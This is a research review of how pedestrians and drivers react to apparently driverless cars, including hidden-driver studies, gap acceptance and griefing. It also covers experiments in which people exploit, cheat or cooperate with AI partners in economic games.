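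In the survey, 43 people said they had been waiting to cross. Only 17 of them had noticed a display before they decided to go, and 10 said it had influenced them. Respondents usually said the car's speed or its distance from the crossing had mattered most. Yet most wanted future automated cars to communicate explicitly, for example with a light, a sound or a hand signal. People evidently want more signals than they use, so asking for a replacement for the driver in a survey is poor evidence that they need one.

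The Nottingham team did not test the car with a visible driver either, and pedestrians could not have crossed behind the car without leaving the zebra crossing. The researcher who worked the displays sat in plain view in the back, so that people would take the car for a robotaxi with a passenger. That researcher could have been hurt and could have described anyone who misbehaved. The calm crossings may therefore be weak evidence of how people would treat a completely empty car.

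None of these studies tested whether people accept shorter gaps when nobody is at the wheel. When a driver times the approach and then yields, pedestrians have no gap to judge. To test the lost-threat explanation, researchers would have to keep the car moving past people who want to cross and record which gaps they take. That is hard to do safely with strangers, which is one reason gap studies mostly take place on closed roads and in virtual reality.

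### Playing with the car, and griefing

Most pedestrians walked past these cars, but a few wanted to find out what the cars could do. In a hidden-driver study from Mexico that Rebecca Currano and colleagues published in 2018, some people played with the car to test its sensors, according to Large and colleagues. The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public's Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles* describes playful pedestrians in Mexico City who nudged their friends towards the car when they saw nobody at the wheel. In the Netherlands, people said they were afraid, and one called the car creepy and described trying to run away from it.

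An empty driver's seat can therefore make some people come closer and others move away. The difference could reflect national habits, or just as easily the street, the time of day or who happened to be passing. The playful people in Mexico City were with friends, which fits the Dutch finding on groups and suggests that part of the fun was having their friends watch.

*Ghost Busting*, an early account of the Nottingham study by Large and colleagues, reports that one survey respondent had seen the car earlier and was curious whether it would stop. A large group of male students stepped into the road and went up to the side of the car. Two others followed it back to where it parked. None of this was aggressive, but an automated car would have had to deal with people standing in its way.

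In *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020) describe the worst behavior their group had seen, ten instances of griefing in five studies over four years and three countries. Each study used an ordinary car with a hidden driver, a fake laser scanner and stickers that read "Driverless Vehicle". The acts ranged from playful to aggressive, and the team released a video of them.

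The researchers borrowed a definition from gaming, in which griefers use a game's rules or physics in unintended ways to distress other players. The comparison suits a car that must stop for anyone in front of it, because a pedestrian can use that safety rule to hold it up. The researchers preferred "griefing" to "bullying" because not everyone meant to be violent or demeaning. They still counted the playful cases, reasoning that anything that delays the car could be a problem for its developers and passengers. In the full paper of the same name, they proposed what they called speculative principles for designing cars that can cope with such behaviour.

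The ten cases show that some people will harass a car that appears to be empty, even with interviewers working nearby. The rate of harassment is unknown because the researchers did not report the total number of encounters. They also did not report how many people harassed a similar car with a visible driver on the same streets. Pedestrians sometimes shout at human drivers, bang on bonnets and deliberately dawdle in front of cars, so some of the ten might have done the same to any driver.

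A study would have to be large to settle whether pedestrians harass a car less when they can see a driver. If, hypothetically, 1% of pedestrians harassed a car with no visible driver and 0.25% harassed the same car with a visible one, researchers would need about 1,700 encounters in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. Hensch and colleagues filmed fewer than 1,700 encounters in total in Chemnitz. Observers would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as harassment. The coders in Nottingham recorded glances, gestures, walking speed and phone use, but had no category for blocking or touching the car.

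The motives are even less certain than the rate. A sticker that reads "Driverless Vehicle" could encourage curious people to test what the car will do, so these cases may owe as much to curiosity as to the absence of a witness. Researchers are also unlikely to get interviews with people who have just hit a car. The attacks on real robotaxis provide better evidence about anger and damage, though that evidence has its own uncertainties.

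### What people thought they were looking at

Researchers add sensors and stickers to a hidden-driver car so that people will notice that it appears driverless. Moore and colleagues, quoted by Berge and colleagues, judged in the crosswalk study that few people would probably have noticed the missing driver without these additions. A robotaxi without conspicuous sensors might therefore pass for an ordinary car much of the time.

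| Study | What the car carried | Reported no driver | Thought it drove itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothenbücher and colleagues, driver hidden | Sensors and "autonomous car" stickers | 80% | 87% |
| Hensch and colleagues, driver hidden | Light bar | 79% | 59% |
| Hensch and colleagues, driver visible | Light bar | Up to 48% | Up to 31% |
| Large and colleagues, driver hidden | Lights or display on most circuits, project branding | Not given | 52%; another 31% unsure |

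About the same share of people noticed the missing driver at Stanford and in Chemnitz, so the stickers and the Silicon Valley setting may have contributed to the gap in belief. In Chemnitz, up to 31% of those who met a van with an ordinary driver in plain view may have taken it for an automated one. The Nottingham researchers write that over 80% believed the car was driving on its own, but that figure includes 20 people who were not sure as well as the 33 who said yes.

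Berge and colleagues found that, across other hidden-driver and similar studies, the share of participants who believed the vehicle was automated ranged from 40% to 100%. Experiments at opposite ends of that range do not test the same thing, even if their cars look identical.

Li and colleagues tried to find out which cue makes people think a car is autonomous. They showed 101 people online videos of hidden-driver cars and asked about the car's features and the viewers' own feelings. Noticing that there was no driver was the only significant predictor of believing that the car was autonomous. This suggests that the empty seat matters more than the props that label the car as autonomous, although people who look carefully enough to notice the seat probably notice other things too. A better test would use four versions of one car, with and without the props, and with and without a visible driver.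 The props would be responsible if people treated the car oddly whenever it carried them, even with a driver in view, and the apparent absence of a driver would be responsible if people did so only when the seat looked empty.

### Novelty, campuses and discovery

Nearly everyone in these studies was meeting such a car for the first time, and most met it only once, which is enough to learn how newcomers react. But the threat and curiosity explanations both depend on what happens over months of contact, and the method is badly suited to following that because people find out about the hidden driver. In Nottingham, students who went up to the side of the car on the first day saw the driver's arms and talked about it. From the second day, the researchers posted along the route also had to keep inquisitive people away. Their presence protected the illusion, but it also discouraged the close inspection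 and teasing that researchers studying unattended machines would want to record.

Campus pedestrians are also an unusual group. In Nottingham, 42 of the 64 survey respondents were between 18 and 24. Students may be more willing to test how a car reacts, or more relaxed about technology, and they have less to fear on a campus with a 20 mph limit. The costume can be used off campus, though. Business Insider reported that Ford and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute drove a van with a disguised driver for miles on public roads in northern Virginia to see how pedestrians and cyclists reacted.

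Even so, the method has an advantage over a laboratory because the pedestrians are really trying to get somewhere and a real car is coming towards them. Nobody has told them to cross, and they can do things the researchers never thought to ask about, such as thanking a car that seems to have no driver. Of the 520 pedestrians in Nottingham, 63 gestured at the car, and 47 of those gestures looked like thanks. It is also easy to add a proper comparison, since the driver only has to take off the costume.

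### Deceiving passers-by

Researchers cannot ask pedestrians for permission beforehand without spoiling the experiment, so they deceive people first and explain later, if at all. Stanford's research compliance office approved this. Rothenbücher and colleagues told people who stopped for an interview about the study, and used video of them in meetings and publications only if they agreed. But they analysed the footage of everyone, and at least 37 of the 67 people gave no interview. The cyclists at the traffic circle were going too fast for anyone to stop them safely. Many of the people who weren't interviewed may still think they met a self-driving car.

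In Nottingham, the researchers at the roadside wore high-visibility jackets and would explain the study in broad terms, but had instructions not to reveal whether the car was really driverless. Large and colleagues did not specifically tell pedestrians about the filming because the campus is open to the public. Filming people in public is common in traffic research, but staging an encounter between them and a moving car is harder to justify, particularly when the driver sets off again as somebody is about to cross, as happened on the second day at Stanford. A driver who looks out through fabric and steers from the bottom of the wheel also has less margin for error than usual. The Nottingham team reduced this risk by having the researcher in the back watch for pedestrians and talk to the driver throughout. In Delft, Berge and colleagues avoided most of the problem by recruiting volunteers,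 closing the path and explaining the disguise afterwards, but their cyclists knew they were in an experiment.

Griefing adds a risk for the driver. When someone hits or blocks a car because it seems empty, the costumed driver inside cannot shout or get out without ending the experiment. Researchers who tried to provoke more griefing by working at night or sending their staff away would also remove the people who could help the driver.

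## Tests on closed roads, in simulators and in surveys

In virtual reality, researchers can keep a car moving towards a pedestrian to find out how late the pedestrian will still step out. On a closed road, they can ask volunteers to indicate the last moment they would cross. In both settings, they can also repeat the car's approach many times while changing only the driver or the label on the car.

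### Pedestrians and the empty seat

In the most direct test, reported by Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues (2019) in *Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, 20 people at the University of Leeds wore virtual reality headsets and stood beside a simulated one-way street. One car passed, and a second followed 3.5 or 5.5 seconds behind it at 30 km/h. The second car had an attentive driver, a driver looking at a phone, or nobody inside. It stopped for the pedestrian in half the trials. Each person faced 108 approaches in random order.

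People crossed in 85% of trials with an attentive driver, 86% with a distracted driver and 85% with an empty car. When the car kept going, they crossed in 70%, 71% and 70%. The empty car made no reliable difference to how soon people started crossing or how long they took. They started about 0.07 seconds later with the distracted driver than with the attentive one, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

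Their feelings differed much more. On a seven-point scale from least to most safe, they rated the attentive driver 5.7, the empty car 4.0 and the distracted driver 3.0. If a missing driver mattered only because pedestrians lose a source of signals, the empty car and the distracted driver should have scored about the same. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues suggest that a distracted driver leaves pedestrians unsure whether the car is driving itself, while an empty seat makes this fairly clear. Knowing how dangerous distracted drivers are may also have made people feel less safe.

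Pedestrians may often decide before they can see the driver. In a final task, participants pressed a button as soon as they could make out someone at the wheel, on average when the car was 34 metres away. At the start of a 5.5-second gap the car was 46 metres away, so they would have had to wait about 1.4 seconds to see the driver, but across all the trials they set off an average of 0.85 seconds after the first car had passed. At the shorter gap most could have seen the driver from the start, but the driver made no more difference than at the longer one. The researchers removed the car's windows to prevent reflections, so a driver would probably be harder to see on a real street.

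*In a Simulation, Pedestrians Crossing the Road in Front of an Automated* (2022) is the US Department of Transportation's misleading summary of a later journal article on this experiment. According to its headline, the absence of a driver reduced the safety margin, but according to the findings listed beneath it, the shorter gap between cars did.

Rodríguez Palmeiro (2017), in *Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles*, used a real car on a closed road in the Netherlands. A person sat in the driver's seat, sometimes reading a newspaper, while the passenger steered with a joystick. Some versions of the car carried "self-driving" signs on the roof or on the bonnet and doors. Each of the 24 participants saw an ordinary car and the different versions of the disguised one approach from the left or the right. The shortest gap in which participants would start to cross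 (their critical gap) did not differ reliably between versions, and neither did the stress they reported.

Someone always sat in the driver's seat, so this result concerns attention and labels rather than empty cars. Most participants thought the car sometimes drove itself, although Gill and colleagues, discussing the same experiment, report that only 40% could tell the two kinds of vehicle apart. Most also said the car's appearance had influenced them, but their critical gaps showed no such effect.

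Hulse also recorded how people shared a path with the automated shuttle pods in London. Pedestrians, joggers and cyclists who met a pod head-on or had one come up behind them usually gave way. However, Hulse compared their behaviour with published findings on human-driven vehicles instead of running a human-driven pod on the same path. People may have given way because the pods were slow, strange or in the way.

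### Identical clips with different labels

Gill and colleagues used identical clips of human-driven cars and found that calling a car self-driving lowered comfort ratings by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from −10 to 10. It lowered safety ratings by 0.20 points, equivalent to the car passing about 0.1 seconds closer to the pedestrian.

The deception worked on most people. After the researchers revealed it, 102 of the 1,133 participants said they had not believed the labels. But 60 of those 102 had earlier reported differences between how the "self-driving" and ordinary cars behaved, so the researchers kept their answers and excluded the other 42. A label alone can evidently make people see a difference in driving style, which is a reason for caution about interviews in which people describe automated cars as smoother or more hesitant than human drivers.

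Gill and colleagues classed 41% of people as sceptics and 34% as optimists. Sceptics were less comfortable with a self-driving car than with a human-driven one, and optimists more comfortable, by the equivalent of at least one second of passing time. The researchers calculated that self-driving cars would have to leave 3.7 seconds more for 85% of people to feel as comfortable as they do with human drivers. These figures probably exaggerate how much people differ, because each person rated only four clips under each label. The study could reliably detect an individual's bias only if it reached about 2 to 3.5 seconds. For comfort, 13.5% of individual biases were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The evidence for a small average bias is much stronger than the evidence for dividing people into sceptics and optimists.

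### Drivers pulling out in front of marked cars

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) tested whether drivers respond differently to a car that looks self-driving. Eighteen men sat in their own cars beside a straight road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands while a Toyota Prius approached at 40 km/h. Each man lowered a hand at the last moment he would still pull out in front of it. The same professional drove the Prius every time, in plain view. On some runs the car carried a fake laser scanner and a "self-driving" sticker, and the driver held the bottom of the wheel to make his hands less visible.

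The men indicated significantly smaller critical gaps for the marked car. The test statistic implies that nearly all 18 did so, if the researchers compared one average per driver. Drivers who then read that the car was very safe and could predict what others would do cut their critical gaps further, from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds on average. A warning that the car might miss things had no reliable effect. Some participants said they felt safe because a driver was there to take over. If so, a visible person can make people bolder by reassuring them about the machine, much as the safety passenger did in Soni and Fox's slow crossing game.

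Practice may explain some of the difference. The first run was a trial with the unmarked car, followed by three more unmarked runs and six marked ones in random order. Eighteen drivers doing three unmarked runs each would give at most 54 observations, but Soni and colleagues report 69 valid ones, so they must have included the trial. If people accept smaller gaps once they are used to the task, including the trial runs would make the unmarked car look more intimidating than it was.

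The markings were also easier to see than the driver. At 40 km/h, critical gaps of 6.5 to 8.8 seconds put the car 73 to 98 metres away, well beyond the distance at which the pedestrians in Leeds could make out a driver. A scanner on the roof probably affects decisions made that early more than an empty driver's seat does.

*Gap Acceptance Behavior at Priority Intersections* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2022) describes a driving simulator experiment in which 95 people pulled out from side roads into traffic where half the cars were automated. When the automated cars drove like human-driven ones, marking them as automated reduced the average critical gap, the shortest gap a driver would accept, only from 6.43 to 6.33 seconds. Marking mattered more when the automated cars drove distinctively, because participants had driven among them before reaching the junctions and could learn what to expect.

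| Average critical gap, in seconds | Defensive automated cars | Aggressive automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Automated cars unmarked | 6.53 | 6.31 |
| Marked, pulling out in front of an automated car | 6.15 | 6.86 |
| Marked, pulling out in front of a human-driven car | 6.66 | 6.69 |

Drivers accepted the smallest gaps in front of marked cars that drove defensively and the largest in front of marked cars that drove aggressively. This fits the lost-threat explanation, in which people exploit a machine only if they expect it to give way. The evidence is weaker than the table may suggest, because different people met the defensive and aggressive cars, and Reddy and colleagues analysed 948 accepted gaps as though each came from a different driver, although each driver supplied about ten. The difference between defensive and aggressive unmarked cars also only just passed the study's threshold for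 significance.

Reddy's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, reconciles the road test results with those from the simulator. Drivers who do not recognise automated cars tend to imitate the way the cars drive, while those who do recognise them act according to how much they trust them. Behaviour changes most when drivers are in front of the automated car, which then has to react to them. In Rozenburg, too, the label affected how closely drivers pulled in after overtaking but not how closely they followed.

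Other tests give mixed results. In a simulator trial for Britain's GATEway project, TRL, a transport research organisation, found that drivers pulled into smaller gaps when more of the traffic was automated. But whether the car they pulled out in front of was itself automated made no significant difference. Soni and colleagues cite a German simulator study in which 17 drivers under time pressure were more likely to pull out in front of automated cars, and a motorway simulation in which marking the automated cars changed nothing. Time pressure may matter because it gives drivers a reason to exploit the cars' caution.

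### Anger and bullying

Drivers talked about exploiting automated cars before most had encountered one. GeekWire reported on a study by the London School of Economics and the tyre company Goodyear in which a British participant said of the cars, "They're going to stop and you're just going to nip round." Liu (2022), in *Social interactions between human and machine drivers*, describes four surveys meant to measure such attitudes.

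*Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?* (Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 495 people in China and 503 in South Korea. Participants read about 11 situations on the road and rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to act aggressively towards either a human driver or an automated vehicle. They reported a greater intention to bully the automated vehicle. "Bullying" included some fairly ordinary bad driving, such as overtaking a slow car on the wrong side. General attitudes to automated vehicles explained less than 1% of the variation in these intentions, so dislike of the technology is a poor explanation for them.

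In the second, *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, Liu, Zhai and Li showed 956 people a video of a car braking suddenly and repeatedly in front of another. They told some participants that the car behind had a human driver and others that it was automated. People judged the aggression less harshly when the victim was automated, but only if the questions reminded them who the victim was. This supports the lost-victim explanation, but a driver who is not thinking about who is in the other car may treat both kinds alike.

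The third survey, by Li, Wang and colleagues and first published in 2021, reversed the roles by asking 622 people how angry they would feel if another vehicle did something annoying, such as driving slowly. People imagining an automated vehicle reported more anger than those imagining a human driver doing the same thing. In the automated-vehicle group, people who thought the vehicle was less capable of planning and acting tended to be angrier. They may have been less willing to make excuses for a machine, or people already annoyed by automated cars may also think the cars are stupid.

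This contrasts with the forgiving pedestrians at Stanford, who met a single unusual car and could tell others about it afterwards. Survey respondents imagine the annoyance without experiencing the novelty. In a 2021 survey cited by Liu, Lee and colleagues found that people considered a self-driving car's actions unintentional but still chose to respond more aggressively.

In the fourth survey, Li and Liu described nine everyday situations and found that people intended to be as polite to automated cars as to ordinary ones. The result was the same when they asked about impolite behaviour instead. Liu suggests that people may treat automated cars more harshly only when the situation already involves bad driving, or that the questions did not make the kind of car prominent enough. Another survey, by Ma and Zhang, found greater aggression towards automated vehicles among people with aggressive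 or moderate driving styles, but not among careful drivers. If that holds on the road, a few drivers may account for most of the aggression.

All these surveys compare a human driver with an automated one. None compares an automated car carrying a visible person with an empty one, so they cannot show whether a passenger's presence would restrain anybody.

### Why intentions and crossings disagree

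*Wait or cross?* (2026) reviews two studies that seem to contradict each other. In an Australian questionnaire, 493 people reported being more willing to make risky crossings in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones. But when Dommes and colleagues (2021) tested 60 people in virtual traffic in Versailles, participants started later and took longer to cross in front of automated cars. *Wait or cross?* also notes that the Versailles participants accepted shorter gaps when an automated car gave way in the near lane while ordinary cars approached in the far one. They may have relied on the first car giving way and paid too little attention to the far lane.

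Questionnaires measure what people believe about a kind of vehicle, and someone who believes that automated cars always stop can safely answer that they would step out. In a virtual-reality headset, the same person has to judge the speed and distance of a particular car. Those cues are much stronger than any difference between drivers, and the pedestrian may not be able to see the driver at all.

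Surveys can also draw people's attention to something they would miss on the street. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) reports how 153 people said they would cross in front of a driverless vehicle. When the vehicle had no external display, 41% said they would wait for it to stop, compared with 30% when it had one. On the Nottingham campus, most people waiting to cross had not noticed the vehicle's display before they decided to go.

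People may be more careless at virtual crossings than at real ones because they cannot get hurt, or more careful because they have been asked to cross safely and are rarely in a hurry. The drivers in Rozenburg saw a real car but did not pull out, so they only indicated which gaps they would accept. Participants in Soni and Fox's crossing game really moved, but the printed instructions told them that the passenger would stop the trial if they were at risk and that they would then count as "dead", which meant only that the crossing had failed.

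People who experience every condition can easily compare them, which helps researchers detect small effects but may also encourage participants to respond to what they think is being studied. In a Canadian virtual reality study, people appeared to prefer interacting with automated vehicles. Hulse notes that participants had priority over the automated vehicle but not over the human-driven one, so the result may have reflected the rules of the road.

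### What the null results rule out

The Leeds experiment had only 20 participants but 1,776 usable trials. If those trials are treated as independent, a rough calculation puts the effect of an empty seat at no more than about 4 percentage points in either direction for the crossing rate, and about a third of a second in either direction for when people set off. Those limits rule out a large drop in caution among young British adults who meet an empty car on a virtual street. The experiment tells us less about critical gaps because it used only two gap lengths. A person whose critical gap fell from 5 to 4 seconds would still reject the 3.5-second gap and accept the 5.5-second one.

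The closed-road experiment by Rodríguez Palmeiro is less able to rule out an effect. With 24 people who each meet every version of a car, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of about 0.6 standard deviations, or about 0.6 seconds if individual shifts have a standard deviation of one second. If only half the participants believe the car is automated and only believers react, believers would have to shift by about 1.2 seconds to produce that average. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the 0.4 seconds that Gill and colleagues estimated for comfort.

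By a similar rough calculation, marking a car that drives normally had an effect of no more than about 0.4 seconds, in either direction, on drivers in the simulator. A small average can still conceal opposite effects that cancel out. In the table, marking seemed to reduce gaps in front of defensive cars and increase them in front of aggressive ones.

These null results provide little evidence about harassment or damage. Participants had a task to do and a researcher watching, and most could not have touched the car. Even on a real street, an observer who sees no harassment in 330 encounters can conclude only that the rate is probably below about 0.9%. At that rate, a car that meets 1,000 pedestrians a day could still be harassed nine times a day.

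### The missing passenger experiment

No published experiment seems to have compared how people behave around a driverless car with and without a visible passenger. The closest is the online video study described earlier, which hid the passenger behind a tinted windscreen, but its participants only rated what they saw.

Recent experiments have focused on how automated cars behave. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Yang, Chang and colleagues had 50 New York drivers meet automated cars at virtual junctions. Some cars always gave way, some never did, and others responded to the participant as a human driver might. The responsive cars caused less stress and hesitation, but the researchers did not vary whether anyone was visible inside. Soni and Fox (2026) had a person on board for every crossing. Without that person, they would have needed another way to stop the vehicle in an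 emergency.

A virtual experiment would be much easier. Researchers could put a figure in the back seat of a car on the Leeds street, awake on some approaches and asleep on others, and include the empty car for comparison. The cars would have to be slow and close enough for pedestrians to see inside, and participants would need a wider choice of gaps. They would also need a reason to make the car wait, such as a small payment for each crossing completed on time.

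## Laboratory experiments on cheating, exploiting and hurting machines

Economists often study selfishness with short cash games in which one player can gain at another's expense. If some players believe their partner is a person and others believe it is software, the experimenter can measure how much that belief affects how they play. The games don't require anyone to judge a car's speed, and they carry no risk of injury. Other researchers give people a chance to lie for money, or ask them to hit a robot.

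### Exploiting a partner who cooperates

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, recruited players in the United States through an online labour market. In their Trust game, two anonymous players meet once and cannot talk. The first player can end the game immediately, which gives each player 30 points (60 cents), or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chooses between 70 points each ($1.40) and taking 100 points ($2) while the first player gets nothing. Taking the 100 points earns the second player an extra 60 cents and costs the first player $1.40.

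Participants played against either another person or software that the researchers described as being developed to reason much as people do. The software cooperated as often as people had in the same role. Participants who moved second shared the money with 75% of the humans who trusted them, but with only 34% of the AI partners. They had expected humans and the AI to trust them about equally often (79% and 83%). Self-protection doesn't explain the difference, because the partner had already taken the risk by the time they chose.

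The software would have earned more if it had never trusted these partners. Ending the game guarantees the first player 30 points, so trusting earns more on average only if more than three in seven second players share (3/7 × 70 = 30). At the rates above, trusting earned about 53 points on average for a human and 24 for the software. Software that learned from its earnings would soon stop trusting people, but an automated car can't do the same because it has to brake for anyone who steps out.

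The same researchers tried other games, and later took two of them to Japan.

| Game | Players | Extra gain from exploiting a cooperative partner | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player (US) | 403 in both roles | $0.60 | 75% | 34% |
| Reciprocity, final choice (US) | 326 in both roles | $1.00 | 43% | 22% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (US) | 201 | $0.60 | 49% | 36% |
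| Chicken (US) | 204 | $0.60 | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt (US) | 205 | None; it costs $1.00 | 86% | 80% |
| Trust, second player (Japan) | 397 in both roles | ¥60 | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (Japan) | 203 | ¥60 | 41% | 42% |

In Stag Hunt, a player who lets down a cooperative partner finishes ahead of that partner but earns less than they would by cooperating. The small difference in how participants treated human and AI partners was not statistically significant. Americans showed little interest in beating the software at their own expense, so they seem to have exploited it for the money. The results for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are less certain than those for Trust, because Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests and both differences would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test.

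In the Reciprocity game, the first player opens, the second can then do the first a favour with no prospect of earning more by it, and the first decides whether to return the favour or take everything. Players who took everything from an AI that had done them a favour felt significantly less guilty than those who did the same to a human.

One common explanation is that people treat robots as outsiders. In Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, the neuroscientist Agnieszka Wykowska compares robot abuse to ostracizing an out-group. But in earlier experiments with these games, people cooperated less with outsiders because they expected outsiders to cooperate less. Karpus and colleagues found no such distrust of the AI. Their players expected it to be generous and took advantage of that.

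In a repeat of the Trust game, the researchers told half the players that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, but people still exploited it. By contrast, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew that its winnings went to another person. A robotaxi company may be more like the institution than the person.

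In one experiment, people in Japan received a translation of the instructions used in the United States. In the Trust game, the gap between how people treated human and AI partners was significantly smaller in Japan than in the United States. The comparison was inconclusive for the Prisoner's Dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a human averaged 1.5.

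The evidence that Japanese players exploited the AI less than Americans did is stronger than the evidence that they did not exploit it at all, because the Japanese data gave only a 23% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one observed. The researchers suggest that people in Japan may be more willing to believe that robots have feelings, or more likely to imagine a human who gains or loses by the machine's performance, but they have not tested either idea. The American data also came from the earlier study, so the two groups played at different times as well as in different countries.

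### Lying to a person and to a machine

In the Trust game, the partner bears the loss. An experiment on honesty can have the same party bear the loss in every condition and change only who hears the lie. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times, usually at home, and report the results. Each successful toss earned 2 Swiss francs (about $2), up to a total of 20. Nobody could check the tosses, and the students knew no one would question them about their reports.

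Some students reported to an experimenter by voice call with the video off or by text chat. Others filled in an online form or called an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices. All of them used the same words to answer, "heads" or "tails".

The experimenters could not identify any individual liar, but they could estimate how much lying there was. On average, half of all tosses succeed. If students misreport a fraction *m* of the other half, the share they report as successful is

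*p* = 0.5 + 0.5*m*, so *m* = 2*p* − 1.

In the first round, students using the form reported success on 62% of tosses, which means that they falsely reported 24% of unsuccessful tosses as successes. Across both rounds, the rate of false reports was 7.6% of unsuccessful tosses on the call, 11.8% in the chat, 20.2% with the automated voice and 23.4% on the form. Whether students spoke or typed made little difference. They were not reliably more honest with a recorded human voice than with a form.

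Students misreported an estimated 9% of unsuccessful tosses to a person and 22% to a bot. The University of Michigan School of Information describes these figures as the shares of participants who cheated, but the share who cheated at least once is unknown. Students could have gained an average of 10 francs each by lying about every unsuccessful toss. By these estimates, they gained about 2.30 francs each on the form and 0.80 on the call, so most of them passed up most of the money even when reporting to a machine.

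### Being caught and being judged

The expected punishment was zero in every version of the coin task, so a theory based on the chance of getting caught predicts no difference between them. A few students may still have feared detection, but students who described themselves as risk-averse did not report significantly fewer successes. Maréchal and colleagues conclude that the students cared about what the experimenter would think of them.

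Reporting to a person rather than a machine seems to have discouraged brazen lies more than modest ones. An honest student has a 5.5% chance of getting eight or more successes out of ten, so a total that high looks suspicious. Of the students who reported to a person, 8.4% gave such a total, compared with 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Both groups gave the more believable totals of six or seven about equally often.

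The experimenters knew every student's name and had to pay them according to their reports, so students who used the form or the automated voice knew that someone would handle their results later. They still cheated more than students who reported to a live listener. If the same holds elsewhere, telling customers that staff may review a conversation would be a weak substitute for having a person take part in it.

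Two earlier studies, by Abeler and colleagues (2014) and Conrads and Lotz (2015), found no significant difference in honesty between telephone and computer reports. Maréchal and colleagues object that both studies changed the presence of a person and the use of speech at the same time. But their own comparison of the call with the form also changed both and showed a large difference, so something else must explain the disagreement.

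### Robots as witnesses

A robot that seems to notice what someone is doing may be more effective than the automated voice in Zurich, which only collected answers. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), Petisca and colleagues found that people cheated less with a robot present than when alone if the robot signalled that it was aware of the situation, and Mol and colleagues found the same with a digital avatar. People cheated less even when the robot or avatar could not intervene. Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, in which a humanlike robot monitoring people reduced cheating about as much as a human monitor.

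This can be consistent with the Zurich results because the machines had different roles. The automated voice system took reports after the cheating, gave no sign of understanding them, and had no view of the coin. A robot in the room is present while people decide whether to cheat. Participants may also suspect that the researchers can see everything through its camera, which would make the robot a form of apparent human supervision. To rule this out, a researcher could convince participants that the robot recorded nothing and check whether they still behaved better.

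The appearance of being watched is unlikely to be enough to change how people behave. In several experiments, people became more honest or generous near a picture of watching eyes, but other experiments did not reproduce this effect. A camera-shaped ornament on a delivery robot may also have little effect unless people believe it is connected to something.

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* added a real chance of getting caught and punished, and varied whether a human or a machine checked people's reports. When the rules for checking were clear, people cheated about the same amount with both. When the rules were vague, they cheated more with the machine, and fewer people cheated only partly, as opposed to being completely honest or claiming as much as they could. A machine can evidently deter cheating about as well as a person if people understand how the checks work. Some people seem to have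 taken vague rules as an invitation to cheat when a machine did the checking.

### Telling people that their partner is a bot

Researchers can also use a machine that passes as a person to separate what the machine does from what people believe about it. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, about half with another human and half with a software bot that adjusted its strategy as it learned. They told some people in each group the truth about whether their partner was a human or a bot, and told the others the opposite.

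Without accounting for what people believed about their partner, the cooperation rate was 46% with the bot and 41% with a human. But people cooperated less with any partner they thought was a bot. Disclosing the bot's identity reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel its advantage over human partners. There was no reliable difference in the first round, but one appeared in the second and third, even between people whose partners had made the same moves. Those who believed they were playing with a bot may have started with an open mind and then given it less credit for cooperating.

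The bot's reactions could have widened the gap later on. It had a target payoff and became less likely to seek mutual cooperation as that target fell. When people knew it was a bot and defected more, the target fell further. But the bot's reactions can't explain the whole effect, because people also cooperated less with humans whom the researchers had described as bots.

Telling 190 participants that others did better by treating the bot as if it were human made essentially no difference. Perhaps the participants did not believe the advice, or perhaps they knew it was good but could not bring themselves to follow it.

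These players saw a label for their partner at the start, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have reacted to learning, after 25 rounds, that a friendly partner was software. A customer who learns this halfway through a conversation may feel tricked, or may have enough experience of the bot by then to ignore the news.

### Language models that can talk

The bot in that experiment only made moves, but people can also talk with current language models about what to do. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them with an AI chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the partner got nothing. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another.

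Without conversation, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%. When people could chat before every round with a human partner, they cooperated about 8 percentage points less than with the AI. That difference was borderline significant overall and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the last three games.

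Anwar and Georgalos therefore found no "machine penalty", some researchers' term for people's tendency to cooperate less with machines. But they had no group of humans who played each other without chat. The 49% may already have matched the rate with a human partner, so the experiment cannot show that conversation removed a penalty.

Cooperation was also profitable in this game. The AI usually began by cooperating and retaliated if its partner defected. Against a partner who always responds to defection in kind, a player who cooperates throughout can expect 150 points (30 / 0.2), while one who defects in every round can expect 105 (37 + 17 × 0.8 / 0.2). In the one-off Trust game, the second player has no such reason to share. People may therefore have cooperated with GPT-5.2 more out of self-interest than out of concern for it, much as with the AI in Stag Hunt.

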